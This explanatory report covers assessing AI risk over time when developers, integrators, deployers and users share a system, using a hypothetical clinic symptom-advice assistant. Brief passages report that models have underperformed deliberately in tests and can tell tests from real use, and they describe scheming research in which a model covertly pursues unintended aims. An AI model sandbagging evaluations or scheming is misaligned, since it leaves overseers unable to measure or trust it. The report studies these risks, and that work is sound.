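# Assessing AI risk over time when developers, deployers and users share a system

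## How AI systems are built and assessed, and why one assessment is not enough

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an artificial intelligence system could do, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether it is acceptable. The method comes from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where assessors generally examine a settled design. AI systems are less settled. One organisation usually trains the underlying program, a second builds a product on it, a third puts the product into service, and many people use it. Each of them can make the product safer or more dangerous after the assessors have finished.

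### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained program, such as a large language model that produces text. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, data, safeguards and interface through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. Under recital 97, as *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

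The line between an AI model and an AI system blurs once somebody modifies a product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most official definitions to the frameworks of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, whose successive versions made the distinction less clear. The paper proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs. Under these definitions, further training on medical records changes the model, and a new standing instruction to keep answers short changes only the system, but either change may alter the advice a patient receives.

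Assessors need to distinguish a model from the system that uses it, because the same model can be far riskier in one system than in another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, describes an AI agent as a model with two kinds of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and the scaffold gives the model access to tools and services. A harness may include checkpoints where a person approves the next action. Removing those checkpoints makes the agent riskier without changing the model, so a test of the model alone would not detect the added risk.

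### From training to retirement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad but unspecialised knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it further on radiological images or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and they alternate this with testing until the results meet their specifications. System integration combines the model with an interface, filters and tools, and deployment puts the system into use inside or outside the company. In the sixth stage, monitoring and updating, developers gather feedback and revise the product, often by fine-tuning (more training on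 a smaller, specialised set of data) or by connecting it to databases of recent facts.

These stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. The sixth also repeats earlier ones, because an update is post-training or integration done on a product that people already use. After an update, a system can have the same name and customers but differ from the version that was tested.

Retirement comes after all six. *AI RMF Core* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as a desired outcome a process for phasing systems out safely and without adding to the risk. This precaution makes sense where people depend on a system and need an alternative.

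### One assistant and the parties around it

In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a general-purpose language model, and Company B uses it to build a symptom-advice assistant. B writes the assistant's instructions, connects a medical reference database and adds a filter that sends apparent emergencies to the ambulance service. A network of clinics, C, offers the assistant on its website, where patients use it from home, and at its telephone desks, where nurses consult it during calls.

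A and B are both developers, though people in the industry often call a company like B an integrator. C is the deployer. According to NIST's *Appendix A*, a deployer's tasks include piloting the system, checking that it works with older software and managing changes in how staff work. The nurses and patients are users. A child whose father types in the symptoms is affected by the advice but is not a user. NIST lists such affected people separately because they need not interact with the system.

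| Party | Can change after launch | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | The model's parameters and built-in refusals; which version answers requests; when an old version disappears | Training data, internal test results, known failures, the requests it handles | The clinics' routines; what happened to a patient |
| Company B | The assistant's instructions, database, filters and interface; which model it runs on | Its own tests, A's documentation, conversation logs as far as contracts allow | A's training data and unpublished test results; what happened to a patient |
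| Clinic network C | Who may use the assistant, for which complaints and at what hours; whether a nurse checks the answers | Staff routines, complaints, medical records, later diagnoses | The model's known failures; changes that A and B do not announce |
| Nurses and patients | What they ask, what they leave out, how far they trust the answer | The answer in front of them, the symptoms, what they did next | Error rates; other users' experience |

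The table assumes that A runs the model on its own computers and that B uses it over the internet. If A had published the model for download, A could not recall it or update B's copy.

Nobody in the table sees both the model's known failures and what happened to the patients. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this division as typical of AI supply chains and gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of risks that arose further up the chain. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only in use. Suppose that A has tuned its model towards brief answers, B has instructed the assistant to ask about one symptom at a time, and C limits each session to a few minutes.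 Each choice is defensible, but together they could mean that the session ends before a patient mentions chest pain.

Parties pass on some of the missing knowledge in documents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes this process for hiring software under the AI Act. The company that trained the model gives the software maker a public summary and technical documentation. The software maker then gives a human resources department the product with instructions for use. That department sees the output and tells applicants what part the AI played in the decision. Each party depends on what the previous one chose to disclose, so some information can fail to reach later parties.

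Users can also affect the developer's model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the supply chain as a network of organisations that stretches from hardware makers and the people who label training data to end users, and in which user data often go back to improve the models. If the contracts let A train on the clinics' conversations, the way C's patients describe their symptoms could change the model for all of A's other customers.

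### The steps of a risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An assessment covers the first four, although the standard, strictly read, treats planning as preparation for the assessment.

Planning sets the assessment's scope and criteria. B would state what the assistant is for (say, advising adults about minor complaints), which misuses it can foresee and how much risk it will tolerate. It would also have to decide whether the assessment extends to A's model or to the clinics' telephone desks. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way for an organisation to list what its system depends on, and they expect blind spots where one company's component connects to another's.

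Identification is the search for sources of harm, the events they could lead to and the consequences. One entry in B's risk register might be that the assistant tells a patient with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. A good register also records the assumptions behind each entry, since "a nurse reads every answer" may be true in the first month but no longer true by the sixth. Analysis then estimates how likely the event is and how severe its consequences would be. In safety work, risk usually means the combination of the two, though some standards define it more broadly. Evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria from the planning stage to decide whether B can accept the risk or must reduce it before launch.

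Risk management includes assessment, mitigation and, at every step, communication, record-keeping, monitoring and review. If B concludes that the assistant would miss too many heart attacks, the assessment is complete. Building a better filter, checking that it works and telling C which cases it still misses are other parts of management. The risk from those missed cases is the residual risk, which, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out, falls directly on users and other affected people.

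NIST arranges the same work under four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, accountability and the culture of the organisation, and it runs through the other three.
- *Map* establishes the context, including purposes, users, outside components and likely impacts, and informs a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- *Measure* applies tests and metrics, before deployment and regularly in operation.
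- *Manage* sets priorities among the risks, pays for their treatment, responds to incidents and documents residual risk for buyers and users further down the chain.

The framework's functions match the ISO steps only loosely. Planning and identification fall mostly under *map* and analysis under *measure*, while the judgement about acceptability appears in more than one place. Organisations may also take the functions in a different order and are supposed to keep repeating them. The current version is still NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST is revising it after the White House told the agency, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

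### What tests before release can and cannot observe

AI assessment relies heavily on tests that developers run before release. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. NIST's *Audience* (2023) explains that the NIST framework considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, but much of the testing still happens inside the company that made the model.

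Testing before release is attractive because the developer has full access to the model, can keep it unchanged during testing, can give it the same questions as its predecessor and can still call off the launch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results. Developers have also built these tests into company policy. Ziosi and colleagues find that makers of the most advanced models mostly express acceptable risk as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. A developer can check whether a model has reached a threshold without knowing anything about a clinic that uses it. Evidence from after the launch is scattered among B, C and the patients, and few of them have any routine for reporting it.

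Tests run before release predict real-world behaviour poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". The gap is partly due to faults in the tests. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than they could have. Red teams also miss problems, so finding none is weak evidence that the risk is low.

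The report describes two studies that are relevant to the clinic. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. B might well want its assistant to sound kind, and the usual scores would not show the increase in errors. The other study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

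A better benchmark could have caught the warm models' errors, but no test before release can measure what the parties will do later. C may extend the service to children, A may replace the model, and nurses who checked every answer in spring may be accepting them unchecked by autumn. NIST warns that some risks are latent at first and increase as systems adapt, and that a deployer may not recognise how far its use differs from what the developer intended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise concludes that, for the most advanced systems, an assessment at a single point in time "can quickly become outdated or incomplete". In June 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof about security that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It presented the proof as support for a move to continuous monitoring and updating.

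Early testing is still useful because A can repair faults it finds before launch without putting patients at risk.

### Shared terms and a measure of change

Several bodies have concluded from this that the parties need shared terms. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems with the stated aim of "establishing a common language" for that field. On its web page about *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST (2026) also suggested that the report's categories could give people who monitor AI systems a common language. Reid and colleagues offer their framework to deployers, policymakers and researchers with a similar aim. These are statements of purpose, and each concerns one part of the subject, whereas a vocabulary for AI risk as a whole would have to cover more.

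Terminology in AI risk is inconsistent. Machine-learning engineers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, while risk managers use it to mean comparing a risk with the criteria for accepting it. The AI Act calls C the assistant's "deployer", whereas Reed and colleagues use that word for companies in B's position and call C a user. NIST's November bulletin uses "SI systems", for super intelligence, where the 2023 framework uses "AI systems". A contract that obliged "the deployer" to "evaluate" the assistant could therefore bind either B or C to either kind of evaluation.

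The other conclusion is that the parties need a way to measure how risk changes. NIST's framework calls for mechanisms that track identified risks over time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for ongoing assessment, but neither supplies a common measure. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust measurement methods, that a developer's metrics may not match a deployer's, and that a measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to conceive of risk so that it stays comparable and also reveals a build-up across many systems at once.

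Agreeing on terms would not by itself produce such a measure, and C can count the emergencies the assistant missed each month without waiting for that agreement. But if the count rises in March, C will want to know whether A changed the model, B changed the instructions, or its own nurses stopped checking the answers. To find out, it needs A's and B's records in a form it can compare with its own.

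## What "risk" means to the different parties

Developers, deployers and users can compare their records only if "risk" means the same thing in each, and often it does not. The main standards and laws define the word in several ways, and safety engineers, security teams and financial regulators use it in still other ways.

A useful set of definitions comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which safety engineers know as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. It divides the path to an injury into steps:

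- *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the clinic example, it could be the lasting heart damage of a patient whose treatment comes too late.
- A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the assistant's tendency to mistake a heart attack for indigestion.
- A *hazardous situation* exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. One arises when a patient who is having a heart attack consults the assistant.
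- A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. Here the assistant advises the patient to wait until morning.
- *Risk* combines the probability that harm will occur with the severity of that harm.

Under Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that 400 people with signs of a heart attack consult the assistant in a month, which is the exposure. The assistant tells five of them to wait. Three of the five escape injury because a nurse overrules the assistant or they go to hospital anyway, and the other two suffer lasting damage. The probability of harm is then 2 in 400, or 0.5%, for each such conversation. If C advertised the service and 800 such patients used it each month, about four of them would suffer lasting damage, although the assistant would be no more error-prone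 than before.

### Disputes over harm, hazard and threat

Sources differ on what counts as "harm". Guide 51 covers health, property and the environment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adds negative social developments. The AI Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) do not define harm, but the Act's "serious incidents" include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the assistant gave worse advice to patients writing in a second language, a lawyer might record discrimination even if an engineer using Guide 51 found no injury.

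"Hazard" is more ambiguous. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical devices, gives the example of a software bug that makes a device display the wrong medicine, which a patient takes before going into allergic shock. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medicine are all potential sources of harm. The parties could agree to reserve "hazard" for the last link before the hazardous situation (the wrong medicine) or for the device's outward misbehaviour (the wrong display). Without such a rule, A, B and C would probably each name the link they control. A would list the model's poor recognition of unusual symptoms, B a gap in its emergency filter, and C the bad advice. Anyone who merged their registers would count three hazards on a single path to injury.

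Some standards use "risk source" instead of "hazard", and Gipiškis and colleagues regard the two terms as essentially equivalent. Translation adds another ambiguity because the French word *risque* can mean either "hazard" or "risk" (IEC, 2013).

In security work, a threat usually involves something acting on the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) associates threats with undesirable events that affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. ISO's wording for information security, reproduced by GDPR-Text, links risk to the potential for threats to exploit vulnerabilities. An outsider who might plant false advice in B's medical database is a threat, while the assistant's confusion of heart attacks with indigestion is a hazard even without an attack. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can lead to a hazard or be one type of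 hazard, so a single register could hold both.

AI researchers also speak of "threat models". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) conclude that, for risks from advanced models, this phrase appears to correspond to Guide 51's "hazardous event". In general risk management, a threat can be anything that endangers an organisation's objectives, so a cheaper competitor would be a threat to C.

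### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk managers commonly call the risk before any safeguards "inherent risk", as opposed to residual risk. Guide 51 does not define inherent risk. In a supply chain, the meaning of both terms depends on whose safeguards the assessor has counted.

Suppose that A's model would have given wrong advice to 40 of the 400 patients before safety training and would give it to 20 afterwards. B's filter blocks 15 of those 20 answers, and nurses or the patients' own caution prevent injury in three of the remaining five cases. If severity stays constant, A's residual risk is 20 potential injuries, which is also B's inherent risk. B's residual risk is five, which is C's inherent risk, and C's residual risk is two. Another company can learn little from an entry that reads "residual risk: low" unless it lists the safeguards behind it. The entry can also mislead if A calls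 the risk low because nurses check the answers, and C then lets nurses stop checking because of that rating.

Among safeguards, Guide 51 puts changes to the design first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. It describes protection built into the product as likely to remain effective, but this is less certain for an AI system whose developer can replace the model overnight.

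A person or body, which Feakins and colleagues call the risk owner, must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A training method reduced what Feakins and colleagues call the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But these percentages measure only how often the behaviour occurs, and risk under Guide 51 also includes the severity of any resulting harm.

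### Four definitions and what they require people to measure

Guide 51's definition of risk combines how likely harm is to occur with how severe it would be. The AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as the guide. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, defines risk much more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. NIST's framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and "the magnitude or degree of the consequences", which may also be good or bad.

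| Definition | Outcomes that count | What its user has to measure | Possible entry for the assistant in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Good and bad deviations from the expected | Uncertainty about whether the organisation will meet its objectives | Emergency referrals above or below C's target |
| Guide 51 | Damage to health, property or the environment | Probability of harm, including exposure, and its severity | 2 injuries among 400 exposed patients |
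| AI Act | Harm, which the Act does not define | The same two quantities, after deciding what counts as harm | 2 injuries and perhaps a breach of rights |
| NIST framework | Good and bad consequences of an event | Probability of the event and the size of its consequences | 5 wrong answers, with 2 injuries among the consequences |

NIST's wording refers to the probability of the event, whereas Guide 51 and the AI Act refer to the probability of harm. Someone following NIST might therefore enter five wrong answers under "likelihood" where someone following Guide 51 would enter two injuries. Both could reach the same overall estimate if the NIST user averaged the consequences over all five answers. But anyone who compared only the likelihood columns would conclude that one assistant was two and a half times as dangerous as the other.

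ISO 31000 differs more fundamentally, because it concerns risks that organisations face. C's objectives may well include patient safety, and ISO (2022), a separate risk vocabulary, lists health and safety among the possible kinds of objective. But a patient's injury counts as a risk to C only if it affects an objective that C has adopted. If C buys insurance against negligence claims, its financial risk falls, but the patients' risk of injury stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues are concerned with protecting people, so they prefer Guide 51's definition for the most advanced AI systems and do not count transferring a risk to somebody else as mitigation.

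NIST and Guide 51 also treat good outcomes differently. If the assistant sends 30 patients to hospital sooner and delays treatment for two, a NIST user can record both results as consequences. A Guide 51 user records the two injuries and considers the benefits when deciding whether the risk is tolerable. In a concept paper for the framework, NIST explained that it wanted a more comprehensive view of AI's effects than bad outcomes alone would give. That view is useful for deciding whether to offer the service, but a single net figure could hide a rise in injuries if the benefits rose more.

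These differences are partly deliberate. ISO prefers its own definitions for risks that organisations face, but accepts that particular disciplines may need to replace them. The wording can also change. A European Parliament draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined "significant risk" by several further factors, including the intensity and duration of the effects and whether they could reach many people. The final Article 3 does not include the term. ISO's revision of ISO 31000 was at the committee-draft stage in January 2026. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, warn that the European standards being prepared to support the Act may not match its terminology.

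### One delayed treatment in four records

Suppose a woman with jaw pain and nausea consults the assistant from home late one evening, and it advises her to wait until morning. She reaches hospital nine hours later with a heart attack, and the delay leaves permanent damage. The people involved might record the event as follows.

| Record | Description | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's safety team | The model failed to recommend emergency care | Wrong in 5% of test conversations | "Critical" on A's scale |
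| B's security team | No sign of an attack; case closed | No estimate | No data lost or altered |
| C's risk officer | C missed its target for emergency referrals and may face a claim | One claim every two years | €150,000 |
| The patient | The advice delayed treatment | It happened | Permanent heart damage and six weeks off work |

Each entry may be correct, but nobody can add them up. A's 5% is the rate of wrong answers in tests without B's filter, while C's figure is the rate of legal claims per year. To convert one into the other, an analyst would need to know how many patients with heart attacks use the service, how many errors the filter catches, how many patients disregard the advice, and how many injured patients sue, and none of the four records contains that information.

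The severity column has no common unit either. C's €150,000 is the cost to C, which insurance would reduce without reducing the harm to the woman's heart. B's entry means that its team found no attack, so an analyst who treated it as zero harm and averaged it with the others would understate the risk. The patient's record contains no probability, but it could contribute to a rate if C collected similar records and knew how many patients were at risk.

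Broad categories can also hide a change over time. Khlaaf illustrates risk assessment with a language model that produces biased text, a hazard with "critical" severity and "occasional" likelihood. "Occasional" covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so if A used the same scale, its model's error rate could rise fortyfold, from 0.2% to 8%, without changing category.

### "Safety" and "security"

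B's security team was looking for an attacker, so it closed the case. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) would support that division of work. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It classes incorrect medical advice caused by limited training data as a safety problem, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the system's own, as a security problem.

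For Khlaaf, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing hostile people or conditions from harming the system. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' account in many cases, but the two can differ when someone misuses a system that works normally. If a user asked the assistant which common drugs would poison a relative without being noticed, Khlaaf would treat this as a safety matter because the danger would come from the system's output. Lin and colleagues' emphasis on malicious intent points towards security, though they also note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under "safety".

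The difference affects who investigates. If B cannot yet tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from tampering with the database, a rule based on intent leaves it unclear who should investigate. A register of harmful outputs with a separate field for the cause would avoid this, because the team could record the harm before knowing whether anyone intended it.

The verb "red-team" has the same problem. Khlaaf explains that in cybersecurity, a red team tests how well an organisation detects and responds to a staged attack. AI developers, however, often use the term to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. If A says it has red-teamed the model, B might take this as evidence about A's defences when A has tested only the model's outputs.

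Even "safe" is ambiguous. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. A product can therefore stop being safe because people have become less willing to accept its risk. The guide also advises against using "safe" as a description, because the public may take it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example.

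### Two kinds of systemic risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

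In finance, "systemic risk" usually refers to the danger that trouble in one institution or market will spread through the financial system and damage the wider economy. Gipiškis and colleagues note that such definitions can be somewhat broader than the EU's. A financial regulator would look for shared dependencies and connections, regardless of how capable the AI is.

Suppose that 40 clinic networks and several health insurers rely on an older, modest model from A. A faulty update could disrupt all of them on the same day. A financial analyst would recognise this as a systemic risk, but it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk if the model lacked high-impact capabilities. A highly capable model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen might pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no network of institutions was close to failure. An insurer that used the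 term in both senses would have to specify which one it meant.

### Why a capability threshold is not a statement of risk

The capability thresholds in developers' policies describe what a model can do under given conditions. The risk also depends on who can use the model, how often they try to cause harm, which safeguards stop them, and how severe the harm would be. The same model could pose little danger on an isolated computer and considerable danger as a free download, even though it would score the same on a capability test.

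The EU's rules tie risk even less directly to harm. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the Act also presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number is easier to check than a probability of harm, but it measures computation rather than harm.

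A missing capability can be dangerous too. The assistant in the clinic example harms people because it fails to recognise heart attacks. A more capable model might reduce that risk while increasing the risk that a malicious user obtains useful advice about poisons.

Thresholds are useful because they can help identify low risks. If careful tests show that a model cannot help with a particular kind of attack, that is evidence that the risk from that attack is low. But knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is not enough to estimate how likely an attack has become. Feakins and colleagues compare developers' capability levels with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial equipment, which specify how reliably a protective function must work. Engineers derive an integrity level from a risk assessment. A capability level could serve a similar purpose if the developer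 first worked out how the capability would lead to harm and how much the safeguards had to reduce the risk.

Khlaaf adds that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without specifying where and how people will use it, because the number of possible applications is too large. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. This would suit B and C, whose use is narrow, but would help A less with customers whose plans it does not know.

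### Expected loss and rare catastrophes

Some people use "risk" for a single number, the expected loss. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, include "an expectation of loss" among the possible meanings of the word. The formula is

R = E[L]

where R is the risk, L is the loss from a specified activity over a specified period, and E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average. L is uncertain in advance and may be in euros, injuries or another unit. If the possible outcomes are separate scenarios with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and losses x₁ to xₙ, then

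E[L] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

The formula is useful because it reduces many possible outcomes to a figure people can compare from month to month. It is less useful when systems have very different patterns of loss.

Two hypothetical systems each have an expected loss of €1 million a year. The first is a booking assistant that handles 10 million appointments a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that costs €100. Its expected loss comes from 10,000 errors at €100 each. The second is software that controls infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, across a large group of hospitals. In any year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes many pumps overdose patients at once, with a loss of €1 billion (leaving aside whether money can measure deaths).

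| | Booking assistant | Pump software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | €1 million | €1 million |
| Standard deviation, a measure of how widely the loss varies | About €10,000 | About €32 million |
| Chance of a year without loss | Almost zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing more than €2 million in a year | Almost zero | 0.1% |

Defining risk as expected loss, R = E[L], gives both systems the same risk, although few people would consider them equally acceptable. A hospital group can budget for booking errors but might not survive the pump failure, and later years without an accident would not bring back the patients who died.

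An increase in risk would also be easier to notice in the booking system than in the pumps. If the booking error rate doubled, complaints would rise from about 190 a week to about 380, and the operator could see the increase within days. If the chance of a pump catastrophe doubled to 2 in 1,000 a year, the hospitals would still have a 98% chance of ten years without one, compared with 99% at the original rate, so a clean record would be almost no help in detecting the change.

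Defenders of expected loss can reply that L should reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than its financial cost suggests. This would distinguish the two systems, but the total would then include a value judgement, and readers who saw only the total could not tell how much weight the assessor had given to disaster. Extreme cases are harder because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite expected loss, so even a safeguard that made the catastrophe ten times less likely would leave the total unchanged. They point to the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a risk owner may stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

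Another reply is to report more than the average. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the complete set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where each triplet gives a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An assessor can rank the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. This gives the chance of a loss at least as large as any given amount, which would distinguish the booking assistant from the pump software. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis similarly describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

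The probabilities may be uncertain too. Suppose experts find 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible as the annual chance of the pump failure. Averaging those estimates gives an expected loss of about €5 million, almost all of it from the higher estimate. Reporting both estimates shows the hospitals that better evidence about the software could change that figure a great deal. For Kaplan and Garrick, risk depends on what people know and don't know as well as on what they do. A and C could therefore assign different risks to the same assistant without either miscalculating, because A knows about the model's failures and C knows about its patients.

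A list of triplets can contain only scenarios that somebody has thought of, and an extra entry for "everything else" has no obvious probability. The list also lacks a single total, so two people who agree on every scenario may still disagree about which system is riskier. For booking errors, which are frequent and small, C could reasonably track the expected loss each month, but for the pumps it would need to see the catastrophic scenario and the uncertainty about its probability separately.

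## Who is responsible when no party controls the whole system

When an AI system contributes to an injury, "Who was responsible?" can mean who caused it, who deserves blame, who must pay, or whose job it was to prevent it. The answers may differ in the case where the clinics' assistant advised a woman having a heart attack to wait until morning.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose A's model failed to recognise the woman's symptoms, B's filter let the answer through, and C had no nurse checking answers at night.

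- *Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone whose action or omission contributed to the harm. That includes all three companies if any one of them could have got her to hospital in time.
- *Blame* usually requires that a party knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted differently. If B tested its filter carefully and had no sign that it missed jaw pain, B contributed to the harm but may not deserve blame.
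- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A court might order C to compensate the woman even if C's staff did nothing wrong.
- *Preventive responsibility* is the task of stopping a harm before it happens. B has it if its contract requires monthly tests of the filter, whether or not anyone ever gets hurt.

"Accountability" overlaps with these senses. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats it as mainly forward-looking. An actor has to answer questions from a forum, such as a regulator, which can then impose consequences.

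The party that compensates someone for a harm may be unable to fix its cause. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. C can compensate the woman, but it cannot retrain A's model, so the next patient with the same symptoms may get the same advice.

### Many hands and the accountability horizon

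The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government. Many officials contribute to a policy, so it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever holds the highest office, because that person may not have known what subordinates were doing. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that would include members who objected. He preferred to ask what each official contributed, knew and could have done differently.

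The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all played some part. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the four barriers for systems that learn from data, and examines who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

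Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government, which could call them all to a hearing. A, B and C are separate companies that deal with each other through contracts. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh used the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a party in such a supply chain can see. C knows B and may know that B uses A's model, but it probably does not know which firm labelled A's training data, so it would not know whom to ask if the labels were wrong.

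Each party may see little of the system beyond its own part. Developers steer language models with system prompts, which are standing instructions that take precedence over what a user types. A can write one layer of them and B can add another, often without seeing A's, and the patient sees neither. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the placement of information affects a model's behavior. They used 50 descriptors to tell six commercial models the user's demographic group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. When the models described groups of people, all six showed more bias with the information in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. In 40 scenarios about allocating resources, this placement could also shift the models' rankings further from the baseline. The experiment did not involve patients, but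 it shows that B could change how the assistant treats people by adding a sentence that neither A nor the patient would see.

### How the EU's AI Act assigns roles

When several parties share a system, the AI Act assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three roles: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. In the clinic example, these are A, B and C respectively. A patient who uses the assistant at home has no duties under the Act.

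The difference between provider and deployer matters most for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas that the Act lists, such as education or employment. The provider must manage the system's risks continuously and ensure that it is accurate and robust. The deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and arranging human oversight.

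Article 25 can turn a deployer, or another company in the chain, into a provider in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the assistant is high-risk, C could become its provider by adding a logo, even though patients would receive the same advice. A legal role can therefore change while the risk stays the same, although a contract can divide the work differently in that case.

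After a change of purpose, the original provider still has duties to the new one. Under Article 25(2), as the 2026 Digital Omnibus amended it, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A company that ignored such a warning could take on a provider's duties without any right to the original test results.

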